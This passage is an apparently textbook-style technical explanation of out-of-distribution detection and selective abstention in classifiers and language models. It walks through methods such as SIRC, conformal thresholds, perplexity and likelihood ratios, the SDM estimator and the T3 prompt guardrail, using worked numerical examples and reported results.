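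The share of unfamiliar inputs does not appear in the formula, so the weights have to account for it. If that share fell from 10% to 1%, c_out should fall about elevenfold relative to the other weights. The rule also assumes that answering an unfamiliar input is always a mistake, which is true for new classes but not for the bright cat. If only the appearance of the inputs changed and the class probabilities stayed accurate, Chow's original rule would be enough. But a classifier's probabilities are least trustworthy where it had little training data.

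Using the rule also requires an estimate of the ratio of densities, which familiar examples alone cannot provide. SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis proposed in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), needs no such ratio. It combines the classifier's confidence with a second score s that measures how unusual the features are, such as the residual from ViM. With higher values meaning more anomalous, its score is

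(1 − p_max(x)) · (1 + exp(b(s − a))),

where p_max(x) is now the classifier's own top probability, and a and b are constants that depend on the spread of s among familiar inputs. For ordinary features, the second factor is close to 1, so the ranking is almost the same as the MSP's. The factor grows quickly once s exceeds a.

For example, if s is the number of standard deviations above the average for familiar inputs, a = 3 and b = 1, then a familiar input with a top probability of 95% and s = 0 scores 0.05. An ambiguous familiar input with a top probability of 55% and s = 0 scores 0.47, and an unfamiliar input with a top probability of 95% and s = 6 scores 1.05. SIRC therefore ranks the last two as more anomalous than the first.

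But with multiplication, a confident mistake can get a low score. If the unfamiliar input has a top probability of 99.99%, its score is only 0.002, lower than the confident familiar input's. Narasimhan and colleagues' rule adds its two terms instead, so a large density ratio is enough to make the system abstain, however confident the classifier is.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of them OOD, and its detector has an FPR95 of 60%. The detector accepts 95% of the in-distribution inputs and 60% of the OOD ones.

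| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Unfamiliar | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 9,465 | 535 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 535 rejected inputs, or 7.5%, are unfamiliar. If 20% of the inputs were unfamiliar, the same detector would reject 400 familiar and 800 unfamiliar inputs, so about 67% of the rejected inputs would be unfamiliar.

Whether the 495 familiar rejections are wasteful depends on how many of them prevent wrong answers. Suppose all the unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes and the classifier also mislabels 5% of the familiar ones. Without a detector, it gives 595 wrong answers, an error rate of 6.0%. If the detector's scores are unrelated to errors on familiar inputs, as GRAM's were, its 495 familiar rejections prevent about 25 wrong answers and 470 correct ones. About 530 of the remaining 9,465 answers are wrong, or 5.6%. The system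 therefore declines more than 5% of its inputs to reduce the error rate by 0.4 percentage points.

If the model would have answered half of the 495 rejected familiar inputs incorrectly, about 308 wrong answers would remain, or 3.3%. The detector's FPR95 would be the same in both cases. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, catching errors on familiar inputs can therefore matter more than improving FPR95, unless mistakes on unfamiliar inputs are far more harmful, since the system still answers 60 unfamiliar inputs.

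### What a conformal threshold guarantees

An operator can use conformal prediction to cap the expected share of familiar inputs that the system rejects. The operator runs the detector on held-out familiar inputs and sets the threshold from their scores. With 999 held-out inputs and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 950th-lowest score, and the system rejects any input that scores higher.

If all orderings are equally probable and there are no ties, a new familiar input is equally likely to occupy any of the 1,000 positions in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top 50, which has a probability of 5%. The scores need not follow any particular distribution.

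A guarantee that the system rejects at most 5% of familiar inputs does not require the detector to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A detector that gave every input a random number would satisfy it while accepting about 95% of unfamiliar inputs, because the guarantee does not limit false acceptances. The 5% limit is also an average over all familiar inputs, so if one class makes up 2% of them, the system could reject every member of that class and stay within the limit.

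Conformal prediction can produce sets of labels that contain the correct one at least 95% of the time. A system could answer only when the set has a single label, but Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, points out that the 95% guarantee does not apply to those answers alone. Suppose a two-class system produces both labels for 400 of 1,000 inputs and one label for the other 600. The sets with both labels always contain the correct one, so all 50 permitted errors can fall among the 600 single labels, which would make the system's answers only 91.7% accurate.

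### Learning to abstain on text

In 2020, Kamath, Jia and Liang studied abstention when questions differ in subject or style from the training data. They trained a model on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on a mix of SQuAD questions and questions from other collections. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so they trained a second model to predict when the first model's answers would be wrong. They trained this second model on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, taking the unfamiliar ones from a collection that wasn't in the test. The system could then answer 56% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% when it relied on the first model's own probabilities. Later work on selective generation applies the same idea to free-form text.

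Schmaltz's *SDM estimator* puts more weight on resemblance to the training data. It adds a small trainable layer to a finished language model and uses three quantities from that layer:

- *Similarity*, q, is the number of training examples, counting outward from the nearest, that the model labelled correctly and that have the same predicted label as the new input. The count stops at the first example that fails either condition.
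- *Distance*, d, falls from 1 to 0 as the nearest training example gets farther away. It is 0 beyond the largest distance in the held-out familiar data.
- *Magnitude* is the set of logits, z₁, z₂ and so on.

The probability of class i is

(2 + q)^(d·zᵢ) / Σₖ (2 + q)^(d·zₖ).

With the logits (2, 0), an ordinary softmax gives the first class 88%. If q = 8 and d = 1, the SDM formula gives 10²/(10² + 1), or 99%. If the nearest example is farther away, so that d = 0.5, the probability falls to 91%, and if d = 0, it is 50% whatever the logits are. Reducing d with distance prevents confidence from growing far from the training data, which Hein and colleagues proved happens in ReLU networks.

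To decide when to answer, the estimator searches the held-out familiar data for a region of sufficiently high similarity. In this region, about 95% of each class's examples must have a probability of at least 95% for that class. The estimator answers only inputs that fall in the region and exceed their class's threshold. If it finds no such region, it rejects every input.

Schmaltz tested the method on Phi-3.5, a small open language model, with film reviews as the familiar data and short social-media posts as the unfamiliar data. The task was to decide whether each text was positive or negative. The target for every method was at least 95% accuracy.

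| Method | Reviews answered | Accuracy | Posts answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's own probabilities | 98% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Conformal sets with one label | 89% | 96% | 77% | 85% |
| Added layer with an ordinary softmax | 84% | 99% | 9% | 85% |
| Bayesian last layer | 82% | 99% | 7% | 94% |
| SDM estimator | 68% | 99% | 1% | 100% |

Of these methods, only the SDM estimator reached the target on the posts, but it answered just 1% of them or so. Without abstaining, its classifier would have labelled 88% of the posts correctly. With a perfect error detector, the classifier could have answered about 92% of them at 95% accuracy. The SDM estimator therefore rejected unfamiliar inputs reliably, but it also withheld nearly all the correct answers it could have given.

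Rejecting that many texts may be acceptable if a person can check each one, but otherwise the system is almost useless on the posts. On a separate test of judging whether short statements were true, the estimator answered 12% and was right each time. All the statements it accepted were true, so it never identified a false one. With Mixtral, a larger language model, it found no region that met the 95% requirement, so it rejected every statement.

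## Can detectors recognise unfamiliar text in a language model built for one task?

For a language model fine-tuned for one task, such as summarising news, the fine-tuning texts are a natural reference distribution. Detectors can often recognise texts that differ from these in source or style. New classes within the same kind of text are harder to detect, and some high AUROCs partly reflect differences in text length or format.

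### Two kinds of shift in text

In early studies, transformers pretrained on large text collections detected unfamiliar text better than earlier models (Hendrycks and others, 2020) and separated topics well (Uppaal and others, 2023). But researchers often took the unfamiliar text from a dataset for another task, for example by testing a film review classifier on pairs of sentences from a logic exercise. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) object that such inputs are rare in practice because users usually know what a system is for.

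"Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them" divides a text's features into two groups. *Semantic features* help determine the label, like the words "beautiful" and "boring" in a review being classified as positive or negative. *Background features*, such as whether the review is about a film or a book, are equally common under every label. In a *semantic shift*, a new class appears, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for a meal voucher. A *background shift* is a form of covariate shift in which the subject or style changes but the known labels still apply.

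The maximum softmax probability (MSP) of an ideal classifier does not respond to background shift. Suppose the wording of a review is three times as probable in a positive review as in a negative one. If the labels are equally common, the classifier assigns "positive" a probability of 75%. Replacing "film" with "book" in the review leaves that probability at 75%, even if "book" is a hundred times rarer than "film" under both labels in the training data.

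A language model's *perplexity* does respond to such changes. The model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4. Averaging keeps long texts from looking unfamiliar just because multiplying more probabilities gives a smaller total.

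Arora and colleagues fine-tuned two models of similar size on each familiar dataset: a classifier (RoBERTa) to compute the MSP and a text generator (GPT-2) to compute perplexity. The table shows some of the resulting AUROCs. In the SNLI and MNLI datasets, the task is to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Main shift | MSP | Perplexity |
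|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | Semantic | 0.789 | 0.602 |
| Four classes of encyclopedia entry | Ten other classes | Semantic | 0.888 | 0.754 |
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Background | 0.575 | 0.987 |
| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 0.756 | 0.967 |
| MNLI | SNLI | Background | 0.561 | 0.757 |

The MSP did better in both tests of semantic shift, and perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 tests of background shift. But detecting a background shift is not always useful. The classifier trained on film reviews correctly classified 94.4% of the business reviews, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews. A system that abstained whenever perplexity was high would therefore have withheld mostly correct answers. Abstaining made more sense for the SNLI classifier, whose accuracy fell from 90.1% to 77.9% on MNLI.

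Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detectors on BART, another pretrained transformer, which they had trained on MNLI. The FPR95 was above 95% for SNLI and above 92% for QNLI, a collection of questions paired with sentences that may answer them. The detectors were therefore hardly better than random scores at recognising these two datasets as unfamiliar. But accepting most of SNLI may have been reasonable, because in experiments by Arora and colleagues, a classifier trained on MNLI still labelled 80.4% of SNLI correctly, compared with 84.8% of MNLI.

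Perplexity can fail to detect unfamiliar text when that text is repetitive. When Arora and colleagues tested it on MNLI examples with the phrase "and true is true" added five times, the AUROC was 0.196. Each repetition makes the next one easier to predict, so the altered text looks more familiar than ordinary text.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

The likelihood ratio that corrected image likelihoods also applies to text. The base model, meaning the general-purpose model from which fine-tuning started, takes the place of the separately trained background model:

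LLR(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p_base(x).

Repetitive text is highly probable under both models, so its ratio stays close to 0. Familiar text gets a higher ratio because fine-tuning made it more probable. This works only if the two models respond similarly to repetition.

If both models are accurate, the ratio gives the best possible ranking for unfamiliar texts that follow the base model's distribution. Assuming that they do is reasonable when the designer does not know what users will send, because the base model has learned from a very wide range of text. The assumption is less reasonable for new classes from the same source. For example, fine-tuning on a news site's politics and sport articles also raises the probability of the site's general style, so a science article from that site can get a high ratio.

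The ratio also depends on what the model learned to predict. A summariser usually learns to predict summaries from articles, not the articles themselves. Its training does not directly fit p(x), so the designer may need a separate model fine-tuned on the articles.

### Why a probable output can still be bad

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that translates English into French and a summariser fine-tuned on XSUM, a collection of BBC articles with very short summaries. When the summariser received articles from CNN, a common failure was to output "All images are copyrighted" as the summary.

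Ren and colleagues measured the perplexity of the model's output, whereas Arora and colleagues measured the perplexity of the input. Output perplexity shows how predictable each word was to the model, given the article and the words already written. A stock sentence can be very predictable even if it has nothing to do with the article. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, output perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424, so the summariser tended to be more confident on these than on BBC articles.

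Ren and colleagues therefore used a distance between features. The summariser's encoder reads the article, and its decoder writes the summary. The researchers averaged the encoder's final features over the tokens of the article, and the decoder's over the tokens of the summary. The task has no classes, so they fitted one Gaussian to the averaged features of the training articles and another to those of the training summaries. For the relative Mahalanobis distance, they fitted the background Gaussians to data from a broad collection of web pages. The squared distance to a Gaussian is −2 times the log of its density, plus a constant, so the relative distance is also a likelihood ratio, computed from features instead of words.

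The table gives the AUROCs for the summariser.

| Unfamiliar texts | Output perplexity | Relative distance, input | Relative distance, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

A classifier trained to tell BBC articles from web pages detected the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles even better, with an AUROC of 0.997 on the input. But it gave articles from other publishers about the same scores as chat dialogues. The relative distance placed those articles between the BBC texts and the dialogues, which is more useful if the model can still summarise other news fairly well.

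In translation, the distance measured on the input failed to detect legal texts, with an AUROC of 0.389. These texts had the largest share of words that also appear in the training data. The model also translated them well, so missing them did little harm.

### Combining distance with perplexity

In *selective generation*, a model should produce an output when it is likely to be good and abstain otherwise. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5, using 100 articles or dialogues from each of four sources. They used Kendall's correlation to measure how well each score predicted the ratings. This is the share of pairs of summaries in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, a correlation of 0.25 means that 62.5% of pairs are in the right order.

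| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Perplexity predicted summary quality to some extent on familiar articles, but its correlation with quality fell to 0.068 on the chat dialogues. The distance was almost useless for predicting quality on the BBC articles and did better on the mixture of sources. Much of that improvement may come from identifying the source, since average summary quality differed between sources.

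Ren and colleagues combined the scores by converting each to a percentile rank and adding the two ranks. If one article is at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance, and another is at the 60th and the 30th, the sums are 110 and 90. The system therefore abstains on the first article before the second, although perplexity alone would reverse the order. This rule needs no quality ratings, but the ranks depend on the mixture of inputs used to compute them.

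As the system abstained more often, it declined the Reddit stories and chat dialogues first. It kept nearly all the news articles until it was declining about 30% of inputs. In translation, distance alone beat perplexity only when the system declined more than 65% of inputs, but combining the two scores worked better than using either alone at almost every abstention rate.

### When an average hides the difference

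Averaging the features over all tokens discards information about individual tokens. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with texts of two tokens, each with two features. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

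AP-OOD replaces the plain average with *attention pooling*, a weighted average that gives more weight to tokens pointing in a chosen direction. For the direction (1, 1), the system adds each token's two features. The sums are 2 and −2 for the familiar text and both 0 for the unfamiliar text. A softmax over these sums gives the familiar tokens weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so the weighted average of their sums is about 1.93, compared with 0 for the unfamiliar text.

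The system computes the same quantity over all the tokens in the training data, which gives about 1.93 here. It then squares the difference between this value and the text's own. The result is 0 for the familiar text and 3.7 for the unfamiliar one. AP-OOD learns several directions from the familiar texts and adds up the squared differences. If all tokens had equal weight and there were enough directions, this sum would be an ordinary Mahalanobis distance between averages.

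In the version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Hofmann and colleagues report that AP-OOD reduced the FPR95 from 27.77% to 5.91% with XSUM as the familiar data, but only from 75.19% to 68.13% in translation. Another version, with slightly different figures, gives the FPR95 for each unfamiliar source in the XSUM test. Deep SVDD, the best earlier method in that test, learns to map familiar inputs close to a single point.

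| Unfamiliar texts | Mahalanobis on averages | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 92.2% | 74.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 64.0% | 36.1% | 5.8% |
| Reddit stories | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Chat dialogues | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The other methods already detected stories and dialogues almost perfectly, so nearly all the improvement came from news articles by other publishers. Translation may be harder because its inputs are single sentences. Ren and colleagues point out that short sentences vary less between datasets than whole articles do.

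### Switching off neurons until the answer changes

*Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tested two medical chatbots built on Llama 2, an open language model. EYE-LLaMA specialises in eye medicine and MentaLLaMA in mental health. On questions outside their fields, EYE-LLaMA mostly made up answers, and MentaLLaMA tended to connect its answers to mental health.

The detector is based on the assumption that a specialised model stores knowledge of its field redundantly, across many neurons. If so, switching off neurons should change the model's answer to an unfamiliar question sooner than its answer to a familiar one. The detector finds the 30 most active neurons in a layer and switches them off five at a time. After each step, the model answers again, and a second language model judges whether the meaning has changed. The fewer neurons it takes to change the answer, the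 higher the anomaly score.

The detector converts the score to a *p-value*, the share of familiar questions with a score at least as high, counting the new question itself. If 4 of 99 held-out familiar questions score at least as high, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. The detector does this for three layers and doubles the average of the three p-values. If they are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, the result is 0.10. Rejecting questions with a result below 0.10 rejects at most 10% of familiar ones on average. The doubling preserves this conformal limit even when the layers' scores are related.

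The AUROC for EYE-LLaMA was 0.83 on questions about COVID-19 and 0.91 on medical exam questions from other fields. For MentaLLaMA, it was 0.95 and 0.96. False alarms stayed within the limit for EYE-LLaMA but exceeded it for MentaLLaMA at some of the higher thresholds. Gupta and colleagues attribute the excess to held-out questions that did not represent the training data well enough.

The comparison included only variants of the same neuron-removal procedure, so it does not show whether the detector beats perplexity or a feature distance. Converting a score to a p-value keeps the order of the inputs, apart from ties, so it should barely change the AUROC. Yet with the first of the three layers alone, EYE-LLaMA's AUROC on the COVID-19 questions was 0.53 for the raw score and 0.77 for the p-value. Something else must have differed, perhaps the treatment of questions whose answers never changed.

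The detector may also have flagged some of the exam questions for their format rather than their subject, since all of them were multiple-choice. In a test on eye-medicine questions, about 41% of the questions whose answers changed after ten or fewer neurons were removed were multiple-choice, compared with 10% of those that needed more than 30 removed. The procedure is also slow, because the chatbot may have to write more than a dozen extra answers to each question.

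### Matching texts by length

Text length can mislead detectors in a similar way. Saghir tested an adaptation of D²HScore, a method for finding false statements in a model's answers. The AUROC was 0.919 with ordinary text messages as the familiar data and spam as the unfamiliar data. Saghir then grouped the messages by length and drew equal numbers of ordinary and spam messages from each group. The AUROC fell to 0.530, close to chance.

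Matching messages by length does not always lower the result. On spam, Saghir's own distance score changed only from 0.828 to 0.848, and another detector's result rose from 0.528 to 0.805. Matching also changes which messages the test covers, because it discards any whose length occurs in only one class. For the distance score, only 30% of the messages remained. The first detector's fall from 0.919 to 0.530 therefore shows that it does not separate spam from ordinary messages of similar length, but not how much of the original 0.919 came from length.

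Length could also affect other tests. Arora and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.979 from perplexity when they trained on one collection of film reviews and tested on another. The two collections differ in length as well as style, and perplexity may still depend on length even though it is averaged over tokens.

### Useful features that rank texts backward

Saghir's distance score measures how far a text is from a reference group of 200 to 250 familiar texts. It is the Mahalanobis distance computed on nine features that summarise how a text's internal representation changes from layer to layer in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. In one test, the familiar texts were ordinary tweets and the unfamiliar ones were hate speech. "Unfamiliar" here means different from the reference group, since the language model may well have seen hate speech in pretraining.

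A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of hate speech and ordinary tweets had an AUROC of 0.644 on length-matched tweets held out from training, so the features contained some information about the difference. The distance score used the same features but had an AUROC of 0.444, which means it tended to rank ordinary tweets as more anomalous than hate speech.

Saghir explains this by splitting each group's average squared distance from the reference mean into two parts:

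average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre.

Suppose a single feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the reference group. New familiar texts with the same mean and variance have an average squared distance from the reference mean of 0 + 1 = 1. For unfamiliar texts with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The unfamiliar texts are therefore closer to the reference mean on average, even though their own mean is farther from it.

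The hate-speech tweets showed the same pattern. Compared with ordinary tweets, the position of their centre raised their average squared distance by 0.38, but their smaller spread lowered it by 2.08. When Saghir moved their feature vectors away from their own centre until the two groups had equal spread, the AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545, although the uncertainty range still included 0.5. On spam, where the unfamiliar group was more spread out, equalising the spread lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. A detector could not use this adjustment, because it requires knowing which texts are unfamiliar.

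The backward ranking also appeared in toxic online comments, with an AUROC of 0.467, and in the ironic tweets described earlier. But in ten other datasets, the distance score was clearly above chance in five, and the results for the other five were inconclusive. The evidence comes from a single author and from models with only 360 million to 4 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

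## What is "out-of-distribution" for a model trained on nearly everything?

A language model fine-tuned to summarise BBC articles has an obvious reference distribution, but a general-purpose chatbot does not. Its developers pretrained it on a large share of the public web, so few subjects are completely new to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the style of the prompts, the tools available to the model and its safety rules can still change after pretraining. For such a model, "out-of-distribution" can mean unlike the inputs expected in a given deployment, rare or absent in the pretraining data, or beyond what the model can do.

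### Three meanings that can disagree

Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose language model to answer customers' questions.

| Question | Unlike what the bank expects? | Rare or absent in pretraining? | Beyond the model's ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make pancakes? | Yes | No | No |
| What does this letter from the bank mean? (The customer pastes in a letter written this morning.) | No | Yes | No |
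| Will interest rates be lower in two years? | No | No | Yes |

The bank may want the model to decline the pancake question, even though the model could answer it well. The letter did not exist during pretraining, but the model can easily explain it. Questions about future interest rates are common among bank customers and on the web, but nobody can answer them reliably.

A detector that compares questions with past customer chats would flag only the pancakes. A search of the pretraining data would flag only the letter, and a perfect error detector would flag only the forecast. These differences matter less for a small image classifier, because the same training set usually determines both what the operator expects and what the network has seen.

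### Unlike what the deployment expects

Saghir's tests on tweets and messages used this meaning, as do many detectors for vision-language models. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, can classify a picture by comparing it with any list of class names. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) treat a picture as out-of-distribution if its class is missing from the list, even if CLIP was pretrained on pictures of that class.

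Their detector, *maximum concept matching* (MCM), puts each name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a cat" and computes the sentence's features. It then computes sᵢ(x), the cosine of the angle between the features of image x and those of sentence i. The score is

MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(x)/τ),

where τ is a temperature, which they set to 1. The system abstains if the score is too low.

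Suppose a photograph of a cat has similarities of 0.26, 0.16 and 0.15 to the listed names "cat", "dog" and "rabbit", and a photograph of an airplane has 0.27, 0.26 and 0.26. The highest similarity alone would make the airplane look more familiar. MCM gives the cat 0.357 and the airplane 0.336, correctly ranking the cat as more familiar. Ming and colleagues observed that unlisted objects tend to be about equally similar to all the names, so the gaps between similarities help distinguish them from listed objects. The softmax at this temperature responds mainly to the average gap, as it does in ODIN. If the operator adds "airplane" to the list, the same airplane photograph becomes familiar without any change to CLIP.

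With ImageNet-1K's thousand class names, MCM had an average AUROC of 0.915 over four unfamiliar datasets. Detection was easier with shorter lists of names, with an average FPR95 of 0.3% for ten ImageNet classes and 32.6% for 100. Ming and colleagues explain that the highest similarity stands out less from the average when there are more names.

A list of class names does not always determine whether an image is in-distribution. A photograph may show a dog, which is on the list, beside a bicycle, which is not, and whether the system should accept it depends on what the user wants. *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines MCM with scores for separate parts of the image.

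### Treating harmful prompts as untypical

For a chatbot, the reference distribution can be a collection of acceptable prompts. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) propose a guardrail called T3 that learns from about 40,000 harmless examples and no harmful ones. They argue that harmful prompts, especially those designed to get around a model's safety training, must differ from ordinary language.

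T3 converts each text into feature vectors with three different networks. In each feature space, it draws a ball around every reference text, just large enough to hold that text's *k* nearest neighbours. It records whether a new text falls inside any of these balls and how many contain it. It also draws a ball around the new text, sized by its neighbours among the other texts being tested, and records whether any reference texts fall inside and what share of them do. This gives 12 numbers per text. As in DoSE, a separate model then learns which combinations of these numbers are normal. Because half of the numbers depend on the other texts being tested, a deployed system would have to choose which recent prompts to compare a new one with.

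The table shows results for one version of T3. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts it flagged at the threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts.

| Harmful texts | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive language) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 58.5% |

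Ganguly and colleagues describe the OffensEval result as a 37-fold improvement over the best alternative, a guardrail called DuoGuard that flagged 75.2% of harmless prompts. But in their own results, Perspective API, a commercial moderation service, flagged only 51.7%. On another collection of toxic comments, Perspective API flagged 14.1% of harmless prompts and T3 flagged 17.2%.

The choice of test data may also have helped T3. The harmless examples came from collections of instructions for chatbots and the harmful ones from other datasets, so T3 could partly have been separating offensive posts from instructions by their style, in which case a harmless post might also have scored as atypical. When Ganguly and colleagues took both groups from a single dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot responses, the AUROC was about 0.5. They attribute this to the preferred responses, many of which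 contained toxic language. A detector that uses such responses as examples of acceptable text is unlikely to flag similar ones.

T3 did much better against an attack that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking study questions, with an AUROC of 0.98, so disguise alone does not defeat it. The results depend heavily on which texts the operator puts in the reference collection and how closely harmful texts resemble them.

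### Facts that are rare in the pretraining data

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues found that language models answered trivia questions more accurately when more pretraining documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. Later studies use models with public training data, such as the OLMo family, to count more directly how often facts appear in that data.

*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact each time its two entities appear in the same sentence. For example, a sentence that mentions the Boeing 747 and Boeing Commercial Airplanes counts as evidence of who makes the aircraft. The count is approximate, because a sentence can name both entities without stating how they are related. An entity can also have several names, so *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts mentions of an entity separately from mentions of each name for it.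 The study leaves out entities with a count of zero, because a zero can mean that the software failed to link a name to its entity.

Despite these problems, the counts are informative. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed an OLMo model through pretraining and found that, across languages, the frequency of a fact strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. The relationship appeared early and grew stronger as training continued.

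Two equally rare facts can carry different risks of a false answer, because the risk also depends on how common competing facts are. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that the rate of false answers rises in proportion to the logarithm of a competing fact's relative popularity. Suppose an obscure chemist shares a name with a famous footballer. The risk of confusing them would rise about as much when the footballer goes from appearing 10 times as often as the chemist to 100 times as when he goes from 100 to 1,000.

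*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares facts that were in OLMo 2's training data with facts about later events. It sorts answers by whether the model had seen the fact and whether it answered correctly, and all four combinations occur. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, got about a fifth of the multiple-choice questions about facts it had seen wrong, and about 44% of those about later events right. Some of these correct answers were probably guesses, and related knowledge may have helped with others.

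The gap between seen and unseen facts is probably exaggerated. Ye and colleagues wanted to remove questions that older knowledge could answer, so they discarded a question if any of three OLMo 2 models answered it correctly at least once in 11 open-ended attempts. They acknowledge that this favours questions the models find hard.

They also asked the models whether their own answers were right. The table shows the results for the largest model. The last column gives the accuracy it would have reached by judging every answer right or every answer wrong, whichever is better.

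| Questions | Correct answers | Correct self-judgements | Best constant judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, academic | 83.0% | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| Seen, web | 80.2% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| Unseen, news quiz | 43.6% | 54.8% | 56.4% |
| Unseen, current events | 43.8% | 53.5% | 56.2% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the models judge their answers reliably on facts from training and no better than chance on other facts. But in every row, the models' judgements are only about as accurate as giving every answer the same verdict, whichever verdict is right more often. The drop in accuracy on facts outside training could therefore reflect how often the answers were right, and these figures do not show that the models could recognise their own mistakes even on familiar facts.

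### Signals that a model recognises a name

A system could abstain more selectively if the model's activations showed whether the model knew something. Researchers look for such signals with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes the model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used this method to find directions in the activations that indicate whether the model recognises an entity.

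These directions also influence the answer. By strengthening or weakening them, Ferrando and colleagues could make a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused. The directions affect the parts of the network that normally carry information about the entity to the position where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found them in the base model, so chat training seems to have reused an existing mechanism.

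A model can recognise an entity without having learned the fact in question. For example, it may recognise a famous actor but not have learned where the actor's grandmother was born. A detector based only on entity recognition could accept the question and let the model make up an answer.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) looked for a signal of invented answers among 32,768 autoencoder features. One feature was closely tied to the word "As", which often began refusals. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned topic, phrasing or format, and none was a general marker of invention. The study trained the autoencoder on the base model but examined the instruction-tuned version, so it could have missed a feature that appeared only after tuning.

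The absence of such a marker is compatible with a 2025 explanation that the study discusses, in which a chatbot declines to answer by default and recognising an entity suppresses that response. Under this explanation, the chatbot invents an answer when the response is wrongly suppressed, which would not require a separate feature.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. For example, if that data includes specific dates of birth for people who did not appear in the base model's training data, the model can learn to produce a plausible date whenever a name is unfamiliar. If the answers are "I don't know", it can learn to give that response instead. This resembles the drift toward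 a constant guess in image classifiers, except that the developer chooses the default answer.

### Typos that were truly new

Text that is certainly new to a web-trained model is hard to find. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model (25 million parameters) only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that they expected to contain essentially no typos. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo could not change how it divided a word into tokens.

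As they added typos to the stories, a sparse autoencoder needed more features to describe the model's activations. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features were active in the layer they examined. Suresh and colleagues combine this effect with the autoencoder's error in a single score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

Here x is the activation vector, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and s is the median reconstruction error on the training data. Feature i has strength zᵢ and is active on a share pᵢ of the training examples. A feature active on 1% of examples gets a weight of about 4.6, and one active on half gets a weight of 0, so rare features raise the score most.

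The average score was 527.9 for ordinary stories and 568.7 for the same stories with typos in half the words. With typos in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of the training data. So a change can be completely new to a model and still produce only a weak signal in a single text.

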